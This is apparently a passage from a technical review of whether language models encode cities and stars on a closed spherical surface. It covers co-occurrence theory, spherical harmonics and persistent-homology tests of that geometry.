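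The regression would also be less decisive. If a list of places left out everything within 60° of the 180° meridian, the correlation between longitude and y would be about 0.94, compared with 0.75 for right ascension on an evenly covered sky. Longitude and y would then be hard to separate in the regression, as would latitude and its sine, so the weight on x would become the most useful evidence.

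Neighbouring cities also often share a country or language, so a model can represent them as close together for reasons other than distance. This is less of a problem for the sky, though constellation names do give some clues to position. Eighteenth-century astronomers named many southern constellations after instruments such as the telescope and the microscope, so the type of name gives some indication of declination. It gives much less indication of right ascension, the coordinate that the distance test relies on.

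No study published up to early December 2026 appears to have run the coordinate-by-coordinate regression on places on the Earth. The closest is Tiblias and colleagues' comparison of whole shapes. Gurnee and Tegmark's world list already contains the data for such a regression. A researcher could use prompts such as "the nearest large city to X is", save the activations at the place name and at the end of the prompt, and add enough places in the Pacific and the Arctic to distinguish a sphere from a flat map and a cylinder.

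## Why would places settle on a curved surface?

The text a model learns from may be enough to explain these shapes. Readers of jacob_drori's post objected that word associations also yield rough maps, and one of them linked to a 2009 psychology study that mapped the United States using newspapers. Later work turned the idea into a mathematical theory, which predicts a curved surface even for places on perfectly flat land.

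### Cities that appear together in print

*Language Encodes Geographical Information* (Louwerse and Zwaan, 2009) tested whether newspapers tend to mention neighbouring cities together. The study used 50 large US cities and samples of three to five million words from the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Times* and the *Los Angeles Times*, all from the mid-1990s.

In samples of this size, many pairs of cities never share a paragraph, so direct counts are unreliable. Louwerse and Zwaan instead used latent semantic analysis, which starts with a table of how often each word occurs in each paragraph and compresses it to 300 numbers per word. Two cities get similar numbers if they occur in similar paragraphs, even if they never occur in the same one. Louwerse and Zwaan then arranged the 50 cities in two dimensions to match these similarities as closely as possible. The correlation with the real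 map was 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*. When 28 students in Memphis marked the same cities on a blank sheet from memory, the correlation was 0.56.

News stories often open with the name of a city and its state, which could have helped the method. To check, Louwerse and Zwaan counted how often two city names occurred within four or five words of each other in a trillion words of web text. The correlation was 0.32, so direct co-occurrence also reflects some geography. However, it needed about 250,000 times as much text.

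These maps could not have shown a globe, because Louwerse and Zwaan arranged the cities in only two dimensions. The method also can't distinguish north from south or east from west, since it uses only the similarities between cities.

Avery, Goldstone and Jones (2020), in *Reconstructing Maps from Text*, wrote artificial texts to find out which feature of the text produced the map. They placed 20 cities on invented maps and generated 10,000 statements for each text, such as "A is north of B" or "A is near to B". In half of the texts, every pair of cities appeared equally often. In the others, nearby pairs appeared more often than distant ones. Four standard methods based on word statistics recovered the map significantly better than chance in 23 of 24 tests when nearby pairs were more frequent, but in only 2 of 24 when all pairs were equally frequent.

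These methods relied on how often the names appeared together and made little use of what the statements meant. A fifth method stored every statement and compared the contexts of two cities only when queried about them. It recovered the maps even from the texts with equal frequencies. Co-occurrence is therefore one way to learn a map from text, but a more capable learner could also use what the sentences mean.

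### Why the surface bends

Karkada and colleagues worked out what shape co-occurrence should produce. They start from a table, M\*, that compares how often two words occur near each other with how often they would do so by chance:

M\*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

Here Pᵢ is the frequency of word i, and Pᵢⱼ is how frequently words i and j occur near each other, in this case within 16 words. An entry is 0 if the pair is exactly as common as chance would make it, and it can't exceed 2. If the pair is three times as common as chance would make it, the entry is (3 − 1)/(½(3 + 1)), or 1.

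In simple word embeddings such as Word2Vec, the dot product of two words' vectors (the sum of the products of their matching entries) approximately equals the pair's entry in M\*. The squared distance between the two vectors is then approximately M\*ᵢᵢ + M\*ⱼⱼ − 2M\*ᵢⱼ, so the table determines the shape the vectors form.

Suppose three towns, A, B and C, lie 500 km apart along a straight road, and M\* is 1 for a town paired with itself and halves with every 500 km of separation. M\* is then 0.5 for neighbouring towns and 0.25 for A and C. The squared distance between the representations of neighbouring towns is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1, and between those of A and C it is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 1.5. If the three representations lay on a straight line, the squared distance from A to C would be 4. The path through the representations from A to B to C therefore turns by about 104° at B, although the road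 is straight.

The surface curves because association fades quickly over short distances and slowly over long ones. The first 500 km between two towns removes half of their association, the next 500 km removes only another quarter, and towns 5,000 km apart are barely more associated than towns 10,000 km apart. To fit all these distances, the surface on which the vectors lie has to keep bending into new dimensions, and it would do so even if the Earth were flat.

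### The circle of months

The months of the year are easier to work out exactly, because they are evenly spaced and wrap around. Suppose the entry of M\* for two months depends only on the number of months between them, d, and call that entry C(d). The entry for January and February is then the same as the entry for November and December, or for December and January.

Now take a wave that goes through k cycles a year, so that month m has the value cos(2πkm/12). Multiply each month's value by its entry in the row of M\* for month m, and add up the results. The months d steps before and d steps after m have the same weight, C(d), and the identity cos(a + b) + cos(a − b) = 2 cos a cos b combines their two values. The total is

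λₖ cos(2πkm/12), where λₖ = Σ C(d) cos(2πkd/12),

with the sum running once over all twelve months. The table has returned the same wave multiplied by a number. A pattern with this property is an eigenvector of the table, and the principal components of the embeddings are its eigenvectors, ordered by the size of λ. (Subtracting the mean removes the constant pattern, k = 0.) The sine wave with the same k has the same λ, so the components come in pairs, and each pair puts the months on a circle.

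If C(d) starts at 1 and halves with each month, λ is 1.98 for the wave with one cycle a year, 0.98 for two cycles and 0.61 for three. The one-cycle wave has the largest λ, so a plot of the first two components shows a circle. The third component belongs to the two-cycle wave, so it rises and falls twice around the circle and bends the circle into the shape of a Pringle.

Real text comes close to this. Storan and colleagues computed the table for the months from 17 million words of Wikipedia. They first had to remove most occurrences of "may", because it is usually a verb. The values of λ were 2.17 and 1.59 for the first pair and 0.88 and 0.76 for the second. The average for each interval between months explained 87% of the variation among the entries.

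The months form a circle in the right order even when the data on how often they appear together is removed. Karkada and colleagues showed this by setting M\* to 0 for every pair of months, as though those pairs occurred only by chance, and computing 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. Other words also provide information about the season: "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. They suggest that geography works in the same way, so two towns that no one ever mentions together could still have similar embeddings if they appear near enough of the same words.

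### Curved sheets

A timeline has ends, so it gives an open curve instead of a loop. Karkada and colleagues found such a curve for the years 1700 to 2020, with kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about those wars that the years around them don't follow the general rule.

The waves also explain why linear probes work. A probe can add up waves of different lengths to approximate a straight coordinate, and the fit improves with each wave added. Karkada and colleagues prove that with the first r principal components, the squared error, as a share of the coordinate's mean square, falls at least as fast as r^(−1/D) when r is large. D is the number of dimensions of the concept, 1 for time and 2 for a map. At that rate, halving the error takes twice as many components for a timeline but four times as many for a map, because a plane has many more distinct waves of any given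 length. This fits Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that a few components put places in roughly the right order but accurate positions needed many more.

The proof covers only concepts that wrap around, where the coordinate jumps from its highest value back to its lowest. Smooth waves are slow to reproduce a jump, so the error can fall faster without one. In two dimensions, the proof also joins the left edge of the map to the right and the top to the bottom, which makes a doughnut rather than a globe. Karkada and colleagues checked how fast the error falls for the years from 1900 to 2020, but not for places.

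Karkada and colleagues ran their geographical test on the 48 contiguous US states. They built a version of M\* whose entries fall exponentially with the distance between the centres of two states on a flat map, computed its eigenvectors and coloured each state by its value in each one. The first few patterns varied slowly across the country. The principal components of Wikipedia word embeddings, of a text-embedding model and of Google's Gemma 2 2B looked similar. They judged this similarity by eye, chose the rate of decay the same way, and left out Gemma's first component because it separated the states by the number of tokens in their names.

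From this they conclude that models represent geographic maps as "curved sheets". This is the same kind of curvature as in the example of the three towns on the road, and it is unrelated to the curvature of the Earth. A straight line through the Earth from coast to coast, about 4,500 km, is only about 2% shorter than the route over the surface, so a test on the states can hardly distinguish a globe from a flat map. The states also cover only part of the globe, with an edge all the way round that the theory calls an "open" boundary, so the test could not have shown whether the whole surface closes.

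### Waves on a sphere

Storan and colleagues later extended the theory to a full sphere. The theory for months relies on the fact that shifting all of them by the same amount leaves M\* unchanged. Similarly, rotating the sky leaves M\* unchanged, so the entry for two stars depends only on the angle between them. Storan and colleagues prove that the components of the embeddings are then spherical harmonics.

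Spherical harmonics are to a sphere what sines and cosines are to a circle. They come in groups numbered by degree. The group of degree ℓ contains 2ℓ + 1 patterns, and the patterns get finer as the degree rises.

| Degree | Number of patterns | Formulas, apart from scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | a constant |
| 1 | 3 | x, y, z |
| 2 | 5 | xy, yz, xz, x² − y², 3z² − 1 |
| 3 | 7 | cubic formulas such as xyz and 5z³ − 3z |

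Symmetry explains why the globe coordinates x, y and z are among the eigenvectors of M\*. If we pick a star at position p on an evenly covered sky, we can weight every star's position by its entry in M\* with that star and add up the results. Rotating the sky around the axis through p doesn't change the weights, so the sum must lie on that axis, making it a multiple of p. This holds for every star, with the same multiple λ, so x, y and z are all eigenvectors with eigenvalue λ. If closer stars have larger entries, λ is positive.

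Berdnikov and Liokumovich had asked whether the co-occurrence theory could explain their sky sphere. To find out, Storan and colleagues looked for the harmonics in the top 16 principal components at the layer with the best readout. They gave objects in crowded parts of the sky less weight, because the theorem assumes even coverage.

In five of the seven models, the patterns appeared roughly in order of degree (1, then 2, then 3), and the angle between two objects explained 40% to 58% of the variation in how similar their activations were. It explained 24% in Mixtral-8x22B, which Storan and colleagues call borderline, and 7% in gpt-oss-120b, whose patterns had no clear order.

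For Mistral Large 2, Storan and colleagues also compared each object's position with the theory's prediction, after rotating the two sets of points into the best alignment. They measured the match by the cosine of the angle between the actual and predicted directions, which is 1 for a perfect match. The average cosine was 0.92 (an angle of about 23°) for degree 1 and 0.73 for degree 2. When they shuffled the objects, the averages fell to 0.12 and 0.17.

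These results support the idea that similarity depends on angle, but they don't show how the model arrived at that similarity. Features for overlapping patches of sky would produce the same harmonics if objects further apart shared fewer features.

### In what sense it is "not a sphere"

Storan and colleagues write that the representation consists of spherical harmonics and "is not a sphere". Plotting only the degree-1 coordinates gives a sphere, just as plotting only the first two components of the months gives a circle. But they say the activations also contain the higher degrees, which the plot leaves out.

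The extra dimensions change the distances. Suppose degree 1 accounts for 60% of the variance and degree 2 for the other 40%. For two objects separated by an angle with cosine t, the squared distance is then proportional to

0.6(1 − t) + 0.4(1 − ½(3t² − 1)).

At 90°, where t = 0, this is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. At 180°, where t = −1, it is 1.2 + 0 = 1.2. Objects on opposite sides of the sky would therefore be no further apart than objects a quarter of the way round. On an ordinary sphere, the squared distance would double between 90° and 180°.

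The surface is still closed and has the topology of a sphere, though it isn't round. It has no tears because every harmonic changes continuously over the sky, and it never intersects itself because the degree-1 coordinates alone give each position its own point.

An exactly round sphere would require M\* to increase linearly with the cosine of the angle between two stars. Writers would then have to avoid mentioning opposite stars together about as much as they favoured mentioning neighbours together. But in ordinary text, neighbours often appear together and pairs that are far apart are all about equally rare, so one would expect higher degrees.

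### Four stargazing books

Storan and colleagues also looked for the harmonics in text itself. They checked 24 old astronomy books and kept the four in which M\* correlated significantly with the cosine of the angle between objects. All four are guides to the sky, such as Garrett Serviss's *Astronomy with an Opera-Glass* (1888). They contain 131,000 tokens in total and mention 39 objects often enough to use. The embeddings computed from these books matched the degree-1 prediction with an average cosine of 0.55, compared with 0.22 when the objects were shuffled.

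The match results partly from how the books were selected. The cosine of the angle between two objects is the dot product of their globe coordinates, so choosing books by this correlation selects those whose statistics already contain degree 1. The criterion did not directly select for degree 2, where the match was much weaker, at 0.39. With shuffled objects, the match averaged 0.27, and its 95th percentile was 0.35. The books show that the mechanism can work on real prose when the assumption holds.

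The assumption seems not to hold for most text about stars. Twenty of the books and the 17 million words of Wikipedia failed the test, with a correlation of 0.01 for Wikipedia. Many star names have other meanings, including Peacock, Mimosa and Algol, which is also a programming language. Storan and colleagues calculate from simulations that 32 to 64 times as much text like the four guides, or about 4 to 8 million tokens, would match the degree-1 score of Mistral Large 2. This is a tiny part of a large model's training data.

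But a large model is also trained on everything else, and simple counts over its whole training text would probably resemble those from Wikipedia more than those from a star guide. Context may separate the two. The sky sphere was prominent only when the prompt was about what lies near an object, and such a prompt could bring out what the model learned from stargazing text. Simple word embeddings can't use context this way, because each word has the same vector in every sentence. Karkada and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their theory. In Gemma 2 2B, the arrangement of the months became more circular from layer to layer as the model used the prompt to identify "May" as a month.

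### What the theory predicts for the Earth

Neither Karkada and colleagues nor Storan and colleagues tested places across the whole Earth, but we can calculate what to expect. Suppose that places cover the Earth evenly, that M\* is 1 for a place with itself, and that it falls exponentially with great-circle distance. The strength of a pattern of degree ℓ is

c_ℓ = ½ ∫ C(t) P_ℓ(t) dt, from t = −1 to t = 1,

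where t is the cosine of the angle between two places, C(t) is M\* at that angle, and P_ℓ is a standard polynomial, with P₁ = t and P₂ = ½(3t² − 1). Multiplying c_ℓ by 2ℓ + 1 gives the total for the degree. The table lists each degree's share of the variance that is due to location. The first row uses roughly the rate of decay that Karkada and colleagues chose for the US states, and the second uses a rate three times slower.

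| Distance over which M\* halves | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Higher degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,540 km | 13.0% | 13.7% | 11.5% | 61.8% |
| 4,620 km | 40.0% | 17.4% | 10.6% | 32.0% |

The three globe coordinates would be the three largest components in both cases. In the first row, each coordinate accounts for 4.3% of the variance, compared with 2.7% for each pattern of degree 2. A linear probe for x, y and z would succeed, as jacob_drori's did, but a plot of those three components would leave out 87% of what the embeddings encode about location.

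Straight-line distances between embeddings would track distances on Earth only over short ranges. With the faster decay, the embeddings of two places 5,000 km apart would be 95% as far apart as those of two places on opposite sides of the Earth. A test that compares raw activation distances with the lengths of chords through the Earth could therefore reject a round sphere even if the embeddings lay on a closed and regular surface.

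The theory also gives a reason for the surface to close. People write about Fiji and Samoa together because they are neighbours, even though a latitude–longitude chart puts them at opposite edges. If M\* follows real distance, Suva and Apia should be as close as any other two places 1,154 km apart. With the faster decay, they would be at 64% of the greatest possible distance. If M\* followed distance on the chart, they would be at almost the full distance.

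However, cities are spread unevenly over the Earth, and the oceans are wide compared with the range of the association. Honolulu is about 4,100 km from Los Angeles and 6,200 km from Tokyo. With the faster decay, those distances would become 92% and 97% of the maximum. London and New York would be at 96%, so the Atlantic would be nearly as wide a gap as the Pacific. The continents would form separate patches with weak links between them, and whether the Pacific side closes would depend on a few islands and the places around the Bering Strait. The principal components would also change, since they depend on where the listed places are. They might mainly separate Europe from North America and Asia, and look little like x, y and z. Giving crowded regions less weight, as Storan and colleagues did for the sky, would not fill the gaps over the oceans.

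### Borders, languages and trade

Which places appear together in text depends on more than distance. Towns in one country share a government, newspapers and usually a language. Ports appear together because ships sail between them, and Lisbon has ties to Brazil that it doesn't have to equally distant places in Asia.

To add the effect of borders to the calculation, suppose M\* gains a fixed bonus b whenever two places are in the same country, including when a place is paired with itself. Distances within a country stay the same because the bonus cancels, but every squared distance between countries grows by 2b. If b is 0.5, two towns facing each other across a border are as far apart in the embeddings as two towns in one country that are 1,540 km apart. The surface would break into tiles, one for each country, each shifted in its own extra direction. The tiles could still keep their global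 arrangement, so a probe for globe coordinates might score well even though the surface breaks at every border.

Shared languages and old empires raise M\* for particular pairs of distant places, so Sydney might move towards London and away from Jakarta. If many places share such a tie, it may form a separate direction in the activations, which a linear probe for x, y and z could ignore. The positions the probe recovers would then look tidier than the activations.

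There are already signs of such effects. In Louwerse and Zwaan's study, each newspaper placed the cities of its own part of the country less accurately than the others did. The *Los Angeles Times* had the largest errors in the West, and the two New York papers had larger errors than the *Los Angeles Times* in the Northeast and Midwest. Local coverage evidently follows something other than distance. Storan and colleagues caution that most families of words will not be as symmetric as the theory requires. Their test for choosing books would also be a simple first check for places. A researcher would compute M\* for a few hundred cities from a large sample of text and measure how much of its variation distance explains, before and after allowing for borders and languages.

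### A world where the task sets the shape

In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Core Francisco Park argues that no geometry is the natural one for a model to learn. His early experiments used coordinates on a sphere, but he switched to a flat world, reasoning that a model starts from a random arrangement of cities and has to build its own representation whatever the world's shape. Because the model can compute nonlinear functions, it could solve geometric tasks with a representation shaped like a plane, a sphere or something else.

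The experiments support part of this argument. Park trained small transformers, with six layers and 128 numbers in the residual stream, on questions about cities that had random code numbers for names. The models saw only the answers to geometrical questions and never any coordinates. Each of seven tasks used the same map, but the representations differed greatly:

- Models trained on the distance between two cities formed thread-like structures.
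- Models trained on the angle between three cities formed a two-dimensional surface.
- Models trained on compass directions formed separate clusters.
- Models trained to decide whether a city lies inside a polygon formed a diffuse cloud.

Linear probes could still recover the coordinates from most of these models. Park concludes that "linear probing only surfaces what we look for".

The co-occurrence theory concerns how often names appear together, but Park's models, which were trained only on distances, got those distances as numbers in the answers. If the questions pair cities at random, near and far pairs are equally common, as in the artificial texts from which Avery and colleagues' standard methods could not recover a map. The theory then makes no prediction, so the threads do not contradict it, and the shape has to come from the task. Ordinary text provides both kinds of information,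 because it mentions neighbouring places together and also states facts about where they are.

Park's other main result weakens the case that any shape would work equally well. When he trained models on two or three tasks each, their representations became much more alike, even between models that had no task in common. Their average similarity reached about 0.85 in the later layers, where 1 means the same geometry apart from rotation and size. In a model trained on all seven tasks, the world map was visible in the principal components without any probe. A large language model learns far more than seven tasks, so its geometry may be less arbitrary than that of a model trained on one.

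The small models learned a flat map because every task used flat geometry. The same models could be trained on great-circle distances and directions, first with all pairs of cities equally common and then with pairs of neighbouring cities more common. The first version would show whether the tasks alone produce a closed surface, and the second would show what co-occurrence adds.

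## What can topology show from a sample of cities?

Bending or stretching a surface doesn't change whether it is closed (finite and without an edge). Topology can therefore distinguish a globe from a map with an edge, even when the distances between activations are very different from distances on the Earth. But the test needs places all over the Earth, and cities leave very large gaps.

### Pieces, loops and hollows

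Topologists describe a shape by its Betti numbers. The first three count its separate pieces, the independent loops that cannot shrink to a point without leaving the shape, and the hollows it encloses.

| Shape | Pieces | Loops | Hollows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat map or curved sheet | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cylinder, open at both ends | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sphere | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Surface of a doughnut | 1 | 2 | 1 |

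As *Hidden Holes* (2024) explains, every loop on a sphere can shrink to a point, so the middle count is 0. For example, a rubber band around a globe can slide towards a pole and close up, whereas one around a cylinder cannot shrink to a point.

*Introductory Topological Data Analysis* (2020) points out that a solid disc has the same Betti numbers as a single point, because the whole disc can shrink to a point. Those numbers, 1, 0 and 0, therefore fit a flat map, a curved sheet or a shapeless blob of cities equally well. Only the sphere and the cylinder have a distinctive feature to look for.

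### Growing a linking distance

A list of 1,000 cities is a set of 1,000 separate points, with no loops or hollows. Persistent homology is a method for finding the shape that such points outline:

1. Choose a linking distance and join every pair of points that are closer together than that.
2. Fill in a triangle wherever three points are all joined to one another, and a solid tetrahedron wherever four are.
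3. Count the pieces, loops and hollows.
4. Increase the linking distance and count again, recording when each feature appears and when it vanishes.

Features that last over a wide range of distances are more likely to reflect the shape than brief ones, which may be due to where the points happen to fall.

Suppose the sample is six points on a globe: the two poles and the points on the equator at 0°, 90° E, 180° and 90° W. The straight-line distance from each point is 1.41 Earth radii to four of the others and 2 radii to the opposite point.

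| Linking distance (radii) | Pairs joined | Pieces | Loops | Hollows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.41 | None | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| From 1.41 to 2 | All except opposite points | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Above 2 | All | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, eight triangles form a closed shell, an octahedron. Its six corners are the fewest points that can produce a hollow in this way. Such a hollow can be weak evidence about the shape of the data, because the method adds the triangles and there are no data between the corners.

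With more points, the shell forms at a smaller linking distance. *Finding Multidimensional Feature Manifolds Using Persistent Homology* works through the equivalent case for a loop, with 20 points scattered around a circle of radius 1. The loop appears at a linking distance of 0.85, when the widest gap closes, and vanishes at 1.79. If points covered the circle completely, the loop would appear as soon as the linking distance rose above zero. It would vanish at √3, or about 1.73, which is the side length of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle, because linking the triangle's corners fills in the loop.

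For a perfectly covered sphere, the corresponding figure is a regular tetrahedron, whose corners are arccos(−1/3), or about 109.5°, apart. Adams, Bush and Virk (2024) explain in *The connectivity of Vietoris-Rips complexes of spheres* that the sphere keeps its topology until the linking distance reaches that angle. On the Earth this is about 12,170 km along the surface, or 1.63 radii in a straight line. Lim, Mémoli and Okutan (2020), in *Vietoris-Rips Persistent Homology, Injective Metric Spaces, and The Filling Radius*, connect such results to the filling radius, which measures how far one must thicken a surface before its hollow disappears.

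Mathematicians don't yet know everything that happens on a sphere at larger linking distances. According to Adams and colleagues, the point and the circle are the only connected closed shapes of this kind whose persistent homology has been worked out at every distance. A researcher should therefore look for a hollow that appears below 109.5° and be wary of features that appear only above that distance.

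### How wide are the gaps between cities?

Cities are on land and mostly far from the poles, so even a perfect globe of cities has holes. The hollow appears only when the linking distance is long enough for triangles to cover the widest hole. Leaving places out delays its appearance, but can't make the hollow vanish before the linking distance reaches 109.5°, because anything that filled the hollow in the sample would also fill it on the full sphere.

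The cities' coordinates determine the closing distance. The table gives the longest link needed to cover the globe for four lists of places, each of which also covers the other continents well.

| Places on the list | Longest link needed | Gaps close by |
|---|---|---|
| Only cities of over a million people | Melbourne to Santiago | 101° |
| Smaller cities and towns too, but no Pacific islands | Auckland to Los Angeles | 94° |
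| The same list with Papeete in Tahiti | Hobart to Gqeberha, South Africa | 87° |
| The same list with Easter Island and the bases on Kerguelen and at the South Pole | Dunedin to Easter Island | 64° |

A good list of cities would therefore form a hollow at about 87° and lose it at about 109.5° or later. These angles correspond to straight-line distances of 1.37 and 1.63 radii, an increase of only 19%. Once the list includes Tahiti, the widest gap is over the Southern Ocean and Antarctica, not the Pacific. Adding three remote settlements then helps more than adding thousands of European towns.

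At shorter linking distances, the sample is a sphere with holes, and its counts depend on how many holes remain. A sphere with one hole is topologically a sheet, with counts 1, 0, 0. With two holes it is a cylinder (1, 1, 0), and with three it has two loops and no hollow (1, 2, 0). A researcher who tried no linking distance above 60° could therefore mistake cities on a perfect sphere for a flat map.

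Closing the gaps also means assuming that the surface continues across them. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) examines this "continuous manifold assumption" for the weekday circle, where it means that every point on the shape corresponds to a meaningful value of the concept. The ocean between Hobart and Gqeberha is a real location, but a model may have no representation of it. Prompts about ships, seas and uninhabited islands could supply points there, which would be better evidence of a continuous surface than a triangle 9,600 km wide.

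### A loop around the Arctic

A loop would be much easier to detect than a hollow. Towns circle most of the Arctic at about 60° N, including Bergen, Surgut, Yakutsk, Magadan, Anadyr, Nome, Yellowknife, Iqaluit, Nuuk and Reykjavik. If the sample includes enough of these towns and none nearer the pole, the widest gap in the ring is about 13°. On a globe, the loop would form when the linking distance reached that gap and last until roughly 45°, when triangles could stretch across the Arctic. The straight-line distance more than triples over that range, compared with a 19% increase over the range in which the hollow lasts.

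On a latitude–longitude chart, the same towns lie along a strip with two ends, so they form no loop. The result would depend heavily on Anadyr and Nome, which lie on either side of the Bering Strait. If the model's representation had a tear at 180° longitude, the loop would close late or not at all.

This test can't distinguish a sphere from a cylinder or a flat map centred on the North Pole, because the towns form a ring on all three. But it would rule out the chart with far fewer places and much more tolerance for error. It would also measure the gap at 180°, unlike the three-arc test by Feuerstein and colleagues, which depends only on order.

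### Noise, countries and the choice of subspace

If errors move each city by at most e, the distance between two cities changes by at most 2e. The hollow could then appear up to 2e later and vanish up to 2e earlier, so it is certain to survive only if 4e is less than its original span. For the list that includes Papeete, the span is 0.26 radii, so the hollow is certain to survive only if no city moves more than about 420 km. The probes discussed earlier had typical errors of 758 and 861 km. The hollow might still survive errors of this size, because random errors partly cancel, but it is not certain to.

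The full activations are noisier still. Suppose location accounts for 10% of the variance in a set of city activations, and the rest is unrelated and differs from city to city. On a sphere of radius 1, the unrelated part adds about 18 to every squared distance. The hollow would then appear at √(1.88 + 18), or 4.46, and vanish at √(2.67 + 18), or 4.55, an increase of 2%. For the hollow to be detectable, the unrelated part would also have to add nearly the same amount to every squared distance. If it were spread evenly over 100 dimensions, the amount it adds would typically vary by 14%, far more than the 4% difference between the squared distances at which the hollow appears and vanishes.

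For this reason, researchers usually project activations onto a smaller subspace first. *Finding Multidimensional Feature Manifolds Using Persistent Homology* uses the top 20 principal components, on the grounds that points in the full space are too sparse to form any interesting shape. But the choice of subspace affects the result. A sphere projected onto two dimensions becomes a filled disc, with counts 1, 0, 0. If the top components separate towns from rivers and buildings, as they mostly did for Gurnee and Tegmark, the first pieces to emerge may be groups of places of the same type.

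Countries can also split the sample into pieces. If each country has its own feature, the places within it join at a short linking distance, and the number of pieces falls to roughly the number of countries and stays there over a range of longer distances. *HOLE* (2025) uses the number of pieces to follow how clusters form and merge inside a neural network, and the same count would reveal this pattern for places. Researchers should check it before interpreting any hollow, because two hundred separate clusters arranged around a ball can enclose a hollow without any continuous surface between them.

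The method would be easier to try on the night sky. If the 188 objects studied by Berdnikov and Liokumovich were scattered at random, the gaps between them would typically close at about 40°, leaving more than three times as much room for error as the cities do. But the direction that separates stars from constellations could split the sphere into two shells, each with its own hollow, so a researcher would need to remove that direction or analyse the two types separately.

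### Projecting onto a globe builds in the answer

Finding a hollow in the subspace identified by a globe probe, a linear probe trained to predict x, y and z, would show only that the probe was accurate. An accurate probe puts every city near its true position on the Earth, and the true positions surround a hollow, so persistent homology would find one in the predicted points too.

A linear probe can produce a sphere even from activations that contain no geography. With 1,000 cities and 4,096 random numbers for each, an unpenalised probe can fit every city's globe coordinates exactly, and persistent homology on the fitted points would find the Earth's hollow. Testing on held-out cities prevents this, but the probe could still hide a real tear in the Pacific. If the activations contain longitude as well as x, y and z, projecting them onto x, y and z discards longitude and closes the tear.

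jacob_drori's globe and the sphere fitted by Tiblias and colleagues both come from projections of this kind, so running persistent homology on them would add no evidence of closure. A fair test needs a subspace chosen without the cities' coordinates. Principal components meet this condition, and so would a subspace fitted to coordinates for some regions and then tested on the others, provided that the untested regions included both sides of the Pacific.

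### Higher harmonics

Storan and colleagues found finer wave patterns in the sky representation. These bend the surface but leave it closed, because the degree-1 coordinates x, y and z already keep every pair of places apart. Without degree 1, the surface could have a different topology. The degree-2 patterns are products such as xy and z², which stay the same when x, y and z all change sign. Changing all three signs moves a place to the opposite point on the Earth, so a representation built only from even degrees would merge opposite points. Suva would land almost on top of Timbuktu, which is about 2° from the point opposite Suva.

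The merged surface is a projective plane, which has no edge but does not enclose a hollow in the usual sense. A path from Suva to its opposite point becomes a loop that cannot be shrunk to a point, although going round it twice gives a loop that can. *Topological Data Analysis of Neural Network Layer Representations* (2022) notes that ordinary Betti numbers do not detect this property, called torsion. For the projective plane they are 1, 0, 0, the same as for a flat map. Persistent-homology software often counts modulo 2 instead, which would give 1, 1, 1.

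Even when degree 1 is present, the higher degrees can make the hollow very hard to detect in a sample of cities. If M\*, the measure of how strongly two places co-occur, falls steadily with distance, the gaps still close at 87° and the hollow still vanishes at about 109.5°. But all distant places are then almost equally far apart in the embeddings, so the gaps close and the hollow vanishes at nearly the same linking distance.

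| Representation of the cities | Hollow appears | Hollow vanishes | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round sphere | 1.370 | 1.633 | 19% |
| M\* halves every 4,620 km | 1.236 | 1.295 | 5% |
| M\* halves every 1,540 km | 1.405 | 1.411 | 0.5% |

The last row uses roughly the rate of decay that Karkada and colleagues chose for the US states. At that rate, a small amount of noise would hide the hollow even though the surface is closed. The Arctic loop would withstand noise much better, because it would vanish at a linking distance about 36% larger than the one at which it appears.

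A different problem arises when distances in the model don't increase steadily with distance on the globe. In the earlier example with 60% of the variance in degree 1 and 40% in degree 2, opposite places were no further apart than places 90° apart. On a fully covered globe, links through the middle would then fill the hollow once places 90° apart were joined, instead of at 109.5°. If the gaps between the sampled cities closed at 87°, the hollow would be detectable only between 87° and 90°. Failure to find a hollow is therefore weak evidence against a closed surface.

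### What researchers have tested so far

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have applied persistent homology to a language model's representations of places. The tests of the sky sphere didn't count loops or hollows either.

Researchers already use topological methods in language processing, although *Unveiling Topological Structures from Language* (2024), a survey, describes their community as small. Much of their work addresses other questions. *Hidden Holes*, for example, computes persistent homology separately for each sentence's activations, so the holes it finds are features of individual sentences, not of a concept such as location.

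David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, come closer by applying the method to the seven weekdays. They prompted two large open models, Gemma-31B and Qwen-27B, with new relations among the days. When the prompt described a scrambled cycle, the activations at the end of the prompt formed one dominant loop. When it described a branching tree, the activations for the same seven days formed no such loop. The topology therefore depended on the prompt as well as the words. Cities might likewise form a closed surface with one kind of question but not with another.

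A statistically significant score for a loop can mislead. *Finding Multidimensional Feature Manifolds Using Persistent Homology* grouped features from GPT-2 into clusters and scored how strongly each cluster formed a ring. One cluster had p-values of 0.005 and 0.045 on two versions of the score, but its features responded mostly to the beginnings of truncated texts. The search also failed to find the known circles of weekdays and months, possibly because it sampled too little text or used an unsuitable autoencoder. A study of cities should first show that its method can find a known circle, then compare any hollow in the city data with those in shuffled or random data of the same size.

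### Maps of land and water

Researchers can also make maps from a model's answers. The usual method is to ask the model whether each point on a grid of latitudes and longitudes is land or water, then colour that point on a rectangular map by the probability the model gives to "land". A grid with points every 2° takes 16,200 questions. The maps show smooth blobs for small models and recognisable coastlines for many larger ones.

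The topology of these pictures comes from the grid on which the answers are plotted. The person drawing the map chooses to put 10° E next to 12° E and to end the rectangle at 180°. The same answers could be plotted equally well on a globe, where the left and right edges would meet. Correct answers would produce the same picture whether the model's activations formed a sphere, a torn sheet or an unstructured list of facts.

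A land-or-water map has its own pieces and holes. A model that joins Madagascar to Africa makes a topological error about the land, not about the surface on which it represents places. Counting the continents on the map therefore can't show whether that surface is closed.

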